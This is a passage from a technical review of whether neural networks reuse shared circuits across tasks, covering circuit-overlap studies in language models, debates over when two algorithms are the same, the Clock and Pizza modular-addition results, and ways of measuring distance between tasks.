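Both circuits detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", and use it to decide which word to copy. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task other heads steer them towards the object in question. GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but it gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal was unclear.

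Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads, and a fourth head that makes the model less likely to answer with whatever the head attends to, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as one would predict from the task with names. This shows that the copying heads respond to the same signal in both tasks. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, so this response probably accounts for much of the gain. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make these changes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have solved the task by itself.

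### Circuits for editing strings

Overlap can also run mostly in one direction. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations and found a circuit of neurons for each. Given A B C, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C, and "reverse" returns C B A.

Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30, but this measure can be low even when one circuit lies entirely inside another. If all ten neurons of one circuit are among the 40 of another, the overlap is only 10/40 = 0.25. Dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller circuit instead gives 1. The copy circuit was the smallest, and it lay largely inside the others. The repeat circuit got 90% of copying problems right on its own, but the copy circuit couldn't repeat, as one would expect if repeating uses copying.

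Circuits that overlapped more didn't always perform better on each other's tasks. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more than most, at 0.36 to 0.42, but did relatively poorly on one another's tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues also merged the repeat and reverse circuits. Neither circuit could do "echo", which turns A B C into A B C C, but a circuit containing the neurons of both got 78% right. This is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. Repeating A B C and then reversing the result gives C B A C B A, so the merged circuit can't work by feeding the output of one operation into the other. The full network had also learned "echo" in training, and the merged circuit may contain enough of the neurons that "echo" needs.

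### One adder for months, hours and numbers

The best evidence that a language model has a reusable subroutine comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then turns 14 into February, rather than counting round a circle of 12 months.

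The addition takes place in one MLP block, in layer 18, and relies mainly on 28 of its neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. The researchers selected neurons separately for each task and found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one of the neurons for hours were among the 28 for ordinary sums.

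The neurons work in groups, and each group's activity repeats at a fixed interval, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. For a sum of 14, one group indicates that the number is even and another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, which together narrow down the answer. These intervals suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model became more likely to answer with a number next to the correct one.

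They also patched activity between tasks. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months usually made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. This worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of question. In the other direction, copying activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14. For months, this worked in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model answered 114, an odd side effect that sometimes occurred. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but patching from them produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet reduced the sums to a month.

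Llama seems to do the routing that the networks with two adders never learned. Its attention heads bring both numbers to the last position in the text before layer 18, where the same neurons can add them whatever the question is about. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't trace how the model converts 14 to February. This conversion often fails. Patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of the questions like "twenty months after October" that the model got wrong.

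A model may also fail to use an adder that it has. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The circuit for English also overlapped most with the circuit for digits, and models with more overlap did better in English. Answers to problems in words were almost always wrong when the circuit for digits was barely engaged, and more likely to be right, but far from certain, when it was engaged. De Varda and colleagues note that they can tell which neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute.

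### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A component may appear in two circuits because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic, choosing the right name and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once for attention heads and MLP blocks, and once for single neurons in the MLP blocks.

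They then removed each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on every task. The specificity gap for a task is

(loss from removing its own circuit) − (average loss from removing another task's circuit).

If removing the circuit for addition lowers performance on addition by 50 percentage points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 49 on average, the gap is 1 point, and the circuit is hardly specific to addition. The table gives results for two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

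| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across the examples of a task, but they were almost as important to other tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but they varied greatly from one example to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 whole components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

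Changing the method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. With EAP-IG, circuits of whole components for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

This is a serious objection to inferring a shared algorithm from overlap alone. It applies to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, although they counted only attention heads. Most of the components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues also mention a circuit for comparing numbers in the smaller GPT-2 that has essentially no overlap with the one for names. Their experiment with the wrong colours is better evidence than the percentage, because it tests what the shared heads do.

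The objection has less force against the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, because they carry the number 14 from a question about months into a sum, and a component that was merely necessary for everything would not do that. The finding that these neurons are at work in four kinds of task is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that fewer than 5% of neurons recur within a single task. In Li and Subramani's models, 10% of all the neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, and 3.9% of that is still roughly 900 to 1,400, which could easily include a small, stable adder.

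### The same parts doing different work

Even components that matter specifically to two tasks may do different things in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models prompts stating which of the edges A→B, B→C and A→C are present in a graph. The models had to answer either whether there is a path from A to C through B or whether there is a direct edge from A to C. In one small model, changing only the question more than doubled one attention head's influence on a later head and reversed the direction of its influence on another. When the researchers edited the activity of two larger models to make them read a different edge, the same heads began to respond to that edge.

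*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) draws a similar distinction between using the same heads and getting the same outputs from them. On average, 73% of certain heads involved in a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, and these shared heads also produced the same outputs. Different tasks could share heads too, but the heads often produced different outputs for each task.

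### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap can be just as misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task, in which a model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those for rare words also worked on common words and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. Activity from a prompt with common words could replace activity from one with rare words.

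Repeated searches with the same kind of words also produced different circuits. A network often has several circuits that can perform the same task, and small differences in the data can affect which one a search finds. Makou and colleagues tested their method on small networks that did use separate components for two rules, and it detected the difference.

The two adders might therefore be parts of one large adder with spare capacity. The mask for a + b might have kept only part of it, so that removing that part left enough to compute c + d. The sum a + b would still fail after the removal, because the mask also covers the connections from a and b. Csordás and colleagues report that training the mask repeatedly gives stable results, which counts against this explanation, since an arbitrary choice between spare routes would probably vary from one run to the next.

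A single circuit can also contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 0 means no better than an empty circuit and 1 means matching the full model. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two seem to be different mechanisms. But a circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A researcher who thought the mixture was one task could have mistaken this circuit for one mechanism.

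Ordinary tasks may also be mixtures. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

### Borrowing a result from another circuit

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested directly whether one circuit's output can serve another task. Each task was to move one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle, such as weekdays, months, musical notes or positions on a clock. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found separate circuits of neurons for seven such cycles, with a median overlap of only 0.122.

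Suppose the question is which day comes two days after Wednesday. The researchers switch off the neurons of the circuit for months, which makes the model less confident of the right answer. They then fill in the activity that these neurons had for a question about months, taken from a similar point in the cycle. If the week starts on Monday, Wednesday is 2/7 of the way round, and the nearest month is April, at 3/12. The donor could therefore be "two months after April". The amount of repair is

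R = (patched − ablated) / (full − ablated),

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. R is 0 if patching does nothing and 1 if it repairs all the damage.

Donors that moved the same number of steps in the same direction repaired 0.651 more of the damage (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838) than donors that made a different move, such as "two months before April". The repair depended on whether the operation matched, but a finer measure of the similarity between the circuits' operations had almost no correlation with how well the repair worked.

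These circuits may not be as separate as the overlap suggests. The experiment counts only cases where switching off the neurons for months harms the answer about days, so the model must use those neurons for both. As with the copying circuits, the search may have kept different parts of a shared mechanism. The study is also small. Almost all the evidence comes from one model, and its 42 comparisons reuse the same seven circuits. Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the study, gave only ten usable results.

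### Which claims the experiments support

| Experiment | Same weights? | Same function? | Can one output serve the other task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues: two sums | Mostly not | Yes, both are addition | Not tested |
| Merullo and colleagues: names and colours | Yes, for most heads | Partly: both copy a word but choose it differently | Partly: the copying heads respond to the same signal |
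| Mondorf and colleagues: string edits | Partly | Partly: the repeat circuit can also copy | Not shown |
| Feucht and colleagues: months, weekdays, hours and sums | Yes, 28 neurons | Yes, addition in base 10 | Yes, in both directions |
| Li and Subramani: six varied tasks | Yes for whole components, rarely for neurons | Not shown | Not tested |
| Desai and Pendharkar: moves in cycles | Little overlap, but some common use | Yes, when the moves match | Yes, mainly in one model |

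Only the experiments on Llama's adder support all three claims, and they concern a single operation. Overlap between circuits, which some researchers also use to measure task distance, is evidence only for the claim about weights. Patching between tasks is more informative, but researchers have to know which intermediate result to look for, such as the 14 that comes from adding six months to August (8 + 6) before the model converts it to February.

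## Why one task has many decompositions

A task doesn't come divided into parts, so it can be decomposed in different ways. Several algorithms can compute the same function, and each can be described in more or less detail. At any level of detail, the boundaries between parts can go in different places. A network may also divide the task in a way that no textbook describes.

### Algorithms, levels of detail and boundaries

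Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford return the same distances if no edge weight is negative, but only Dijkstra's uses a priority queue. The inputs and outputs are the same for both, so whether finding shortest paths involves a priority queue depends on the choice of algorithm.

Suppose we pick Dijkstra's algorithm. Removing the smallest item from the queue takes one line, but that line calls other code. If the queue is a plain list, the program finds the smallest item by checking every one, which takes 999 comparisons for 1,000 items. If it is a binary heap, a tree in which no item is smaller than the one above it, the smallest item is at the top. The program removes it, moves the last item to the top, and swaps that item downwards until the order is restored, which takes at most 18 comparisons.

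What Dijkstra's algorithm shares with selection sort depends on how finely we divide them into steps. At the level of whole lines, both repeatedly remove the smallest item. If we divide that removal into smaller steps, they share a scan through a list only if Dijkstra's queue is a list rather than a heap. At the level of single comparisons, Dijkstra's algorithm shares steps with almost every method of sorting or searching.

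The boundaries between subroutines can differ even when the level of detail stays the same. Prim's algorithm, Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford all compute a new key and then keep it if it is smaller than the old one. If a programmer puts only the second step into a routine, all three algorithms can call it. If the routine contains both steps, which is just as natural, Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford can still share it, but Prim's algorithm needs its own because it computes the new key differently.

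The same parts can also be connected in more than one way. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, describe a program Q that turns one string into another and a program P that processes the result. One can run Q, store its output, and then run P, or start P and rerun Q each time P reads a character. If each program takes 1,000 steps and P reads 1,000 characters, the first method takes about 2,000 steps. The second can take about a million, but it uses very little memory because it doesn't store Q's output.

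ExeDec predicts the result of each step before writing code for it, so we can see how the network divides a task. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis*, compared its solutions with the programs used to create the test problems. In RobustFill, where programs mostly join independent pieces of text, ExeDec usually predicted the intended intermediate results. In DeepCoder, where each line can build on earlier ones, most of its solutions used different intermediate results and different code. For example, one problem was to turn [42, −48] into [42, 42]. The intended program is a single operation, the running maximum, which replaces each number with the largest so far. ExeDec instead sorted the list first and reached the answer in a second step.

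Examples may not even determine the function. Another way to get [42, 42] is to compare the original list with the sorted one and take the larger number at each position. For [3, 1, 2], this gives [3, 2, 3], but the running maximum is [3, 3, 3].

Networks trained on arithmetic also split the task up in their own ways. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers add long numbers by processing the digits in parallel, with different algorithms for different positions. By contrast, the method taught in schools uses the same routine in every column.

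### When are two algorithms the same?

Some of this ambiguity would disappear if there were a rule for deciding when two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for such a rule, and Blass and colleagues argue that none exists. The rule would have to be an equivalence relation, which requires, among other things, that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

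One reason for their doubt is that competent people disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 30, the usual version divides 30 by 12, which leaves 6, then divides 12 by 6, which leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Another version only subtracts. It computes 30 − 12 = 18, 18 − 12 = 6 and 12 − 6 = 6, and stops because both numbers are now 6. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, although Euclid described something closer to the second. But someone could count them as different algorithms, because the second is slower and a child who hasn't learned division can carry it out.

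Moving to a simpler programming language doesn't settle the matter, because it can remove the difference between the two versions. On a basic machine that writes the number 5 as five marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can become the same program.

Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm also depends on what people want to do with them. The two ways of connecting P and Q are different algorithms to someone with very little memory available, but the difference may be a detail to someone with plenty of memory and time. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's algorithm from numbers to polynomials cares mostly about the idea behind it.

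The last doubt is that a chain of small changes can connect very different algorithms. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and merging the stacks. This is merge sort if every stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size from five to six hardly makes a new algorithm. But if changing the size by one never does, merge sort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, even though sorting 1,000 papers can take almost 500,000 comparisons with insertion sort and only about 9,000 with merge sort.

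These arguments are convincing against a single rule for all purposes, but a rule could still work for a particular purpose. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023), for example, proposes that two programs express the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces, the records of their intermediate states. Someone has to decide what a trace records. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm differ if it records every subtraction, but not if it records only the final answer.

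A distance between programs could replace the yes-or-no answer. The conditional complexity of one program given the other is an obvious measure, but it can be large even when the algorithm is the same. If somebody adds a million random bits to a program as a comment, the new version has a conditional complexity of about a million bits given the old one. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) instead uses a chain of rewriting rules, each of which must never change what any program computes. The distance is the complexity of the most complicated rule in the simplest chain. Adding one bit to a comment is a simple rule, and applying it a million times doesn't increase the distance.

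Gradual changes add little distance for the same reason. A fairly simple rule can recognise Blass's method and increase the stack size by one. Using it 999 times turns merge sort into a program that handles up to 1,000 papers by insertion sort alone, and the distance between the two is at most the complexity of that one rule. The two programs therefore count as close under this measure, which many people would deny. The measure is also impossible to compute. Doubrovinski proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, even a machine that could determine which programs eventually stop could not estimate all these distances to within a fixed factor.

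### Clock and Pizza

Networks trained on the same task can also seem to learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They used 59 numbers, but the two algorithms are easier to follow with 12.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, 30 degrees apart. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, the Clock algorithm adds their angles, 240 and 180 degrees, to get 420 degrees. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this method in a transformer.

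The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between 8 and 6, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies on the same line in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, which amounts to finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it.

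This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores are usually highest when c is the right answer, but the extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite points.

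Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it always mixed the two inputs in the same way. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores produced from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. This network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three circles that ordered the numbers differently. It had learned several imperfect copies of one method, which tended to fail on different inputs because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

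The researchers then varied how much the attention could adapt to the input. Networks tended to learn Pizza when it could adapt little and Clock when it could adapt more, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, this change required more adaptable attention. All these networks reached 100% accuracy on examples held back from training, so accuracy did not show which algorithm each had learned. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles at all.

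McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together leave one. The groups are only approximate because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

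In a later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) assume that the input to each first-layer neuron is the sum of two waves with the same frequency, one depending on a and the other on b. They also assume that training treats a and b alike. Under these assumptions, they prove that the neurons' inputs form either a filled disc, as in Pizza, or a torus (the surface of a ring), but never the Clock's circle. They also found the disc in trained networks, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released.

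The two sides partly examined different things. Zhong and colleagues relied heavily on the networks' final scores. They measured how much these scores depend on the distance between a and b, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. Their two main networks got 0.17 and 0.85. A disc in the first layer of both networks doesn't by itself explain that difference. As with Euclid's algorithm, the number of algorithms depends on how much detail one compares, and researchers don't yet agree on what a more detailed comparison shows here.

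### Choosing the shortest description

One proposed solution is to choose the decomposition with the shortest description, which is how DreamCoder chooses its library. This may work well for large collections of programs, but for a few short algorithms the choice of description language can determine which decomposition is shortest.

The `relax` routine shows how little it takes. Some languages write `key v` for `key[v]` and `relax u v new` for `relax(u, v, new)`, which changes the symbol counts for Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms:

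| | With brackets | Without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Line written out twice | 42 | 30 |
| Routine defined once and called twice | 47 | 29 |

Under the shortest-description rule, Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms share a routine in the second language but not in the first, even though changing the language changes only the brackets in each algorithm.

The invariance theorem limits such effects, but the limit is too loose to help here. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the language can change any shortest description by up to 1,000 bits. One description could then become 1,000 bits longer while the other became 1,000 bits shorter, so the shorter one is certain to stay shorter only if it leads by more than 2,000 bits. With brackets, and at five bits per symbol, the routine saves 40 bits once Bellman-Ford uses it too. The saving would exceed 2,000 bits only once 34 programs used the routine.

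Programs with short descriptions can also be slow. Bellman-Ford is slower than Dijkstra's algorithm but takes fewer lines to write, even in a language with a built-in priority queue, so the rule would favour Bellman-Ford for finding shortest paths. But if the collection already contains Prim's algorithm, Dijkstra's can be written by changing one line of it, and the rule would probably favour Dijkstra's instead. The preferred decomposition of a task therefore depends on the other tasks in the collection, not on that task alone. This is reasonable for a library, whose purpose is to serve many programs.

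### When data determine the parts

In some cases, no amount of data can settle which decomposition is right. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for one important case in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, where a learner sees pictures and has to find the hidden factors that produced them, such as the position and size of an object. A representation is disentangled if it keeps each factor separate.

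The theorem assumes at least two independent hidden factors, whose joint probability density is the product of their separate densities. The learner sees only the pictures they produce. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations then leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged but mix them so that each new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere. The pictures look the same whether the original or the mixed factors produced them.

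For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve. Then

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and follow the same curve. If z₁ is the position of an object and z₂ its size, then u and v are mixtures of the two. But a world built from u and v can produce exactly the same pictures in exactly the same proportions, so even infinite data can't tell a learner which pair is the real one. The theorem is not limited to bell curves, and also holds when all values in a range are equally likely.

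The conclusion is that no method can find the factors for arbitrary data without a built-in preference that suits the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may still have structure that leads some methods to the right factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for this in more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods on seven sets of images. Random starting values and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

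Hidden factors are not subroutines, however, and this learner never sees a wanted output. A learner that sees inputs and outputs from many related tasks has more information. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks built from weighted sums of modules, like those of Redhardt and colleagues, and a learner with the same modular form. They proved that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, this learner can recover the true modules up to a linear transformation, without training on an exponential number of combinations. In their experiments with limited data, modular networks found solutions that worked on new combinations. Ordinary networks did not, though the larger ones that Redhardt and colleagues later trained did.

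The theorem identifies the modules only up to a linear transformation, which is enough for generalisation but not for determining what two tasks share. Suppose the true modules are A and B, and the learner finds C = A + B and D = A − B. A task with parameters 3A + B is then 2C + D. Every combination of A and B is also a combination of C and D, so the learner can handle new combinations equally well with either pair. But suppose one task uses only A and another uses only B. They share no true modules, but both use C and D, because A = (C + D)/2 and B = (C − D)/2.

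A preference for few modules would favour A and B for these two tasks, but it would favour C and D if most tasks in the collection had parameters A + B or A − B.

Intermediate steps can further narrow the choice of decomposition. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as dividing both sides of an equation, from routing, which determines which result goes where. They prove that, under certain conditions, both can be recovered from the full distribution of written solutions, apart from their names. One condition is that different choices have different visible effects. For example, after 2(x + 3) = 14, the line x + 3 = 7 shows that the writer divided first, while 2x + 6 = 14 shows that they expanded the brackets. Another is that each situation allows only a few sensible next steps.

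Training examples usually show only one solution per problem, which is much less than the full distribution. If every example divides first and then subtracts, a learner can't tell whether this is two skills or one. Kong and colleagues measure what is missing. Let s be the share of the valid solutions to a problem that the examples reveal, with common solutions counting for more. Two distributions can agree on everything the learner sees and still differ by

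2 × the average of (1 − s),

where 2 is the largest possible difference. If the examples always show one of two equally common methods, s is 0.5 and the difference is 1. Reinforcement learning can help, because the model tries out other solutions, but only if it sometimes produces a useful one and the reward favours it.

Kong and colleagues also tested a model on tasks like Yuan and colleagues' string functions. When they left a part out of the reinforcement learning, adding practice on that part alone did not restore performance, but adding combinations that contained it did. This fits the theory, since a part that never appears in varied combinations is hard to separate from its surroundings.

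### Do the decompositions agree on what is shared?

One could reply that none of this matters as long as all good decompositions agree on what the tasks share. Sometimes they do. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network that learns functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)],

with a separate module for each of the two inner functions. Its modules found the right functions except for their scale and an added constant. This is harmless. Adding 5 to the first and subtracting 5 from the second leaves the sum unchanged, and there is still one module for each input. Two tasks that use the same ψ₁ still share it, whatever constant the network has added.

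But the reply fails for the graph algorithms. Whether Prim's algorithm shares its update routine with Bellman-Ford depends on whether the routine also computes the new key, and both versions are good code. The reply also fails for the modules A and B, since the two descriptions predict the same outputs but differ completely in which parts are shared. Anyone who insists that only one description is good needs a reason for preferring it, such as its length, and that reason would then determine what counts as shared. Any distance computed from shared parts also depends on which description is chosen.

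The reply is more useful in a weaker form, which keeps only the claims about sharing that hold under every reasonable description. For example, Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford compute new keys by the same rule, whether that rule has its own routine or is part of a larger one.

Experiments can also settle some of the ambiguity. Negative weights can separate Dijkstra's algorithm from Bellman-Ford, opposite numbers expose a single Pizza circle, and [3, 1, 2] exposes the sorting trick. Tests on such inputs, together with experiments inside the network, can show which of several algorithms a network has learned. They can't show whether removing the smallest item is one part or many, or where a routine should end. Researchers have to choose, and those who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about reuse from the same network.

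## Measures of task distance that need no decomposition

A distance computed from shared parts depends on how someone lists the parts. Other methods need no such list. They compare the examples that specify two tasks, measure the effect of learning one task before the other, or compare the weights that a network relies on for each task.

### What a distance is for

Task distances can help someone with little data for a task find a related task with plenty, or a model that already does a related task. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, use task similarity to choose among 43 models that match pictures with words, without any pictures from the new task. *Cascaded Transfer* (2026) uses a minimum spanning tree of all the tasks, with task distances as the edge weights, to determine which task to train from which.

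A distance could also express how far a system generalises. Knowing that a model solved new tasks means little without knowing how new they were. A common scale would allow comparisons between models, or between models and people. For this purpose, the distance must not depend on the learner being tested. If two tasks count as close whenever that learner transfers well between them, the distances shrink as the learner improves.

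A third use is judging whether one skill can be removed from a model without losing another. A developer may want a model that helps to design vaccines but not biological weapons. If both skills rely on the same knowledge, removing one damages the other. For this use, the distance should depend on the model, because two skills may be separate in one network but mixed in another. A single number therefore cannot serve all three purposes.

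### Symmetry and other properties

In mathematics, a distance D is a metric if it is never negative and meets three conditions:

- D(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same.
- D(x, y) = D(y, x), which is symmetry.
- D(x, z) ≤ D(x, y) + D(y, z), the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct way.

One might also want a distance between tasks that works when their sets of possible answers differ and that doesn't require a training run for each pair.

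Symmetry is usually the first condition of a metric that measures of task distance fail to meet. A network that recognises a hundred kinds of object has little to learn before it can recognise ten of them, but going from those ten to the full hundred requires learning a lot.

It is possible to force symmetry on the conditional complexity K(y | x). Chater and Vitányi take the larger of the two directions:

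D_max(x, y) = max{K(x | y), K(y | x)}.

If a program can approximate a metric from above, and the metric doesn't place too many objects close together, then D_max is at most a constant larger than that metric. Two objects that are close under any such metric are therefore also close under D_max. For example, a photograph and its negative differ in every pixel, but the D_max between them is tiny because "swap black and white" turns either into the other.

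D_max doesn't show which direction takes fewer bits, which someone choosing a source task needs to know. If going from a hundred kinds of object to ten takes 10 bits and going back takes 1,000, D_max is 1,000 both ways.

Representing tasks as points has the same limitation, since the distance between two points is the same in both directions. *Task2Box* (2024) represents tasks as boxes instead. If a small box lies inside one with four times its area, the large box covers all of the small one, but the small box covers only a quarter of the large one. In the paper's diagrams, a task with a large box is a good source task for those whose small boxes lie inside it.

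Some asymmetries come from a measure's formula and not from a difference in learning. Kwon and colleagues' measure averages up to three scores: whether the pictures are of the same kind, how similar the labels are in meaning, and how finely the labels divide things up. It includes the last score only if the target's labels are categories, such as species, and not steps on a scale. Suppose that the pictures match (1), the labels are fairly similar (0.6), and only one of the tasks has categories as labels. With that task as the target, the third score is 0 and the similarity is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53. With the other as the target, the similarity rises to (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, only because the formula leaves out the third score.

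### Comparing the examples

If a dataset specifies a task, a distance between datasets is the most direct choice. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, use the cheapest way of moving one set of examples onto the other, as if each were a heap of sand. In its simplest form, the cost of moving an example with input x and label y to one with input x′ and label y′ is

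d(x, x′) + W(y, y′),

where d is an ordinary distance between inputs, and W is the cheapest way of moving all the inputs labelled y onto all those labelled y′. The distance between the datasets is the average cost under the best matching. It is a metric, provided that labels count only through the inputs they belong to. This makes it possible to compare "cat" and "dog" with "1" and "2", and there is no network to train.

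The measure covers only tasks with a fixed set of labels, and it leaves out how hard the rule is to learn. For example, let the inputs be all strings of ten bits, and let d be the number of bits that differ between two strings. The label is the first bit in task A, the second bit in task B, and whether the number of ones is odd or even in task C. The distance from A to B is 1 and the distance from A to C is 0.5, although most people would say that A is closer to B, since both depend on only one bit. Half of the strings that start with 0 already have an even number of ones, and flipping the first bit of the others produces the remaining even strings, so the move from A to C takes half a flip per string on average. Moving the strings whose first bit is 0 onto those whose second bit is 0 takes one flip on average.

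Optimal transport is also slow on large datasets. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds it up by projecting the data onto lines, where sorting is enough to find the best matching. The faster version still leaves out the same information as the original distance.

*Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (2025) compares answers instead. It takes the best predictor for each task and tests it on the other task's data. The score is the average, over the two directions, of

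(error of the other task's predictor) − (error of the task's own predictor).

The average makes the score symmetric. In the bit example, the correct answers to A and B disagree on half of all strings, as do those to A and C, so both pairs score 0.5. When two tasks have different answers, the score reflects how often and how badly those answers disagree, not how much work it takes to get from one task to the other.

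### Measured transfer

The obvious way to find out whether learning one task helps with another is to test it directly. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) did this in *Taskonomy* for 26 visual tasks, such as finding edges, estimating depth and recognising the type of room. They collected 4 million indoor images and annotated each one for every task, so differences between images can't explain the results.

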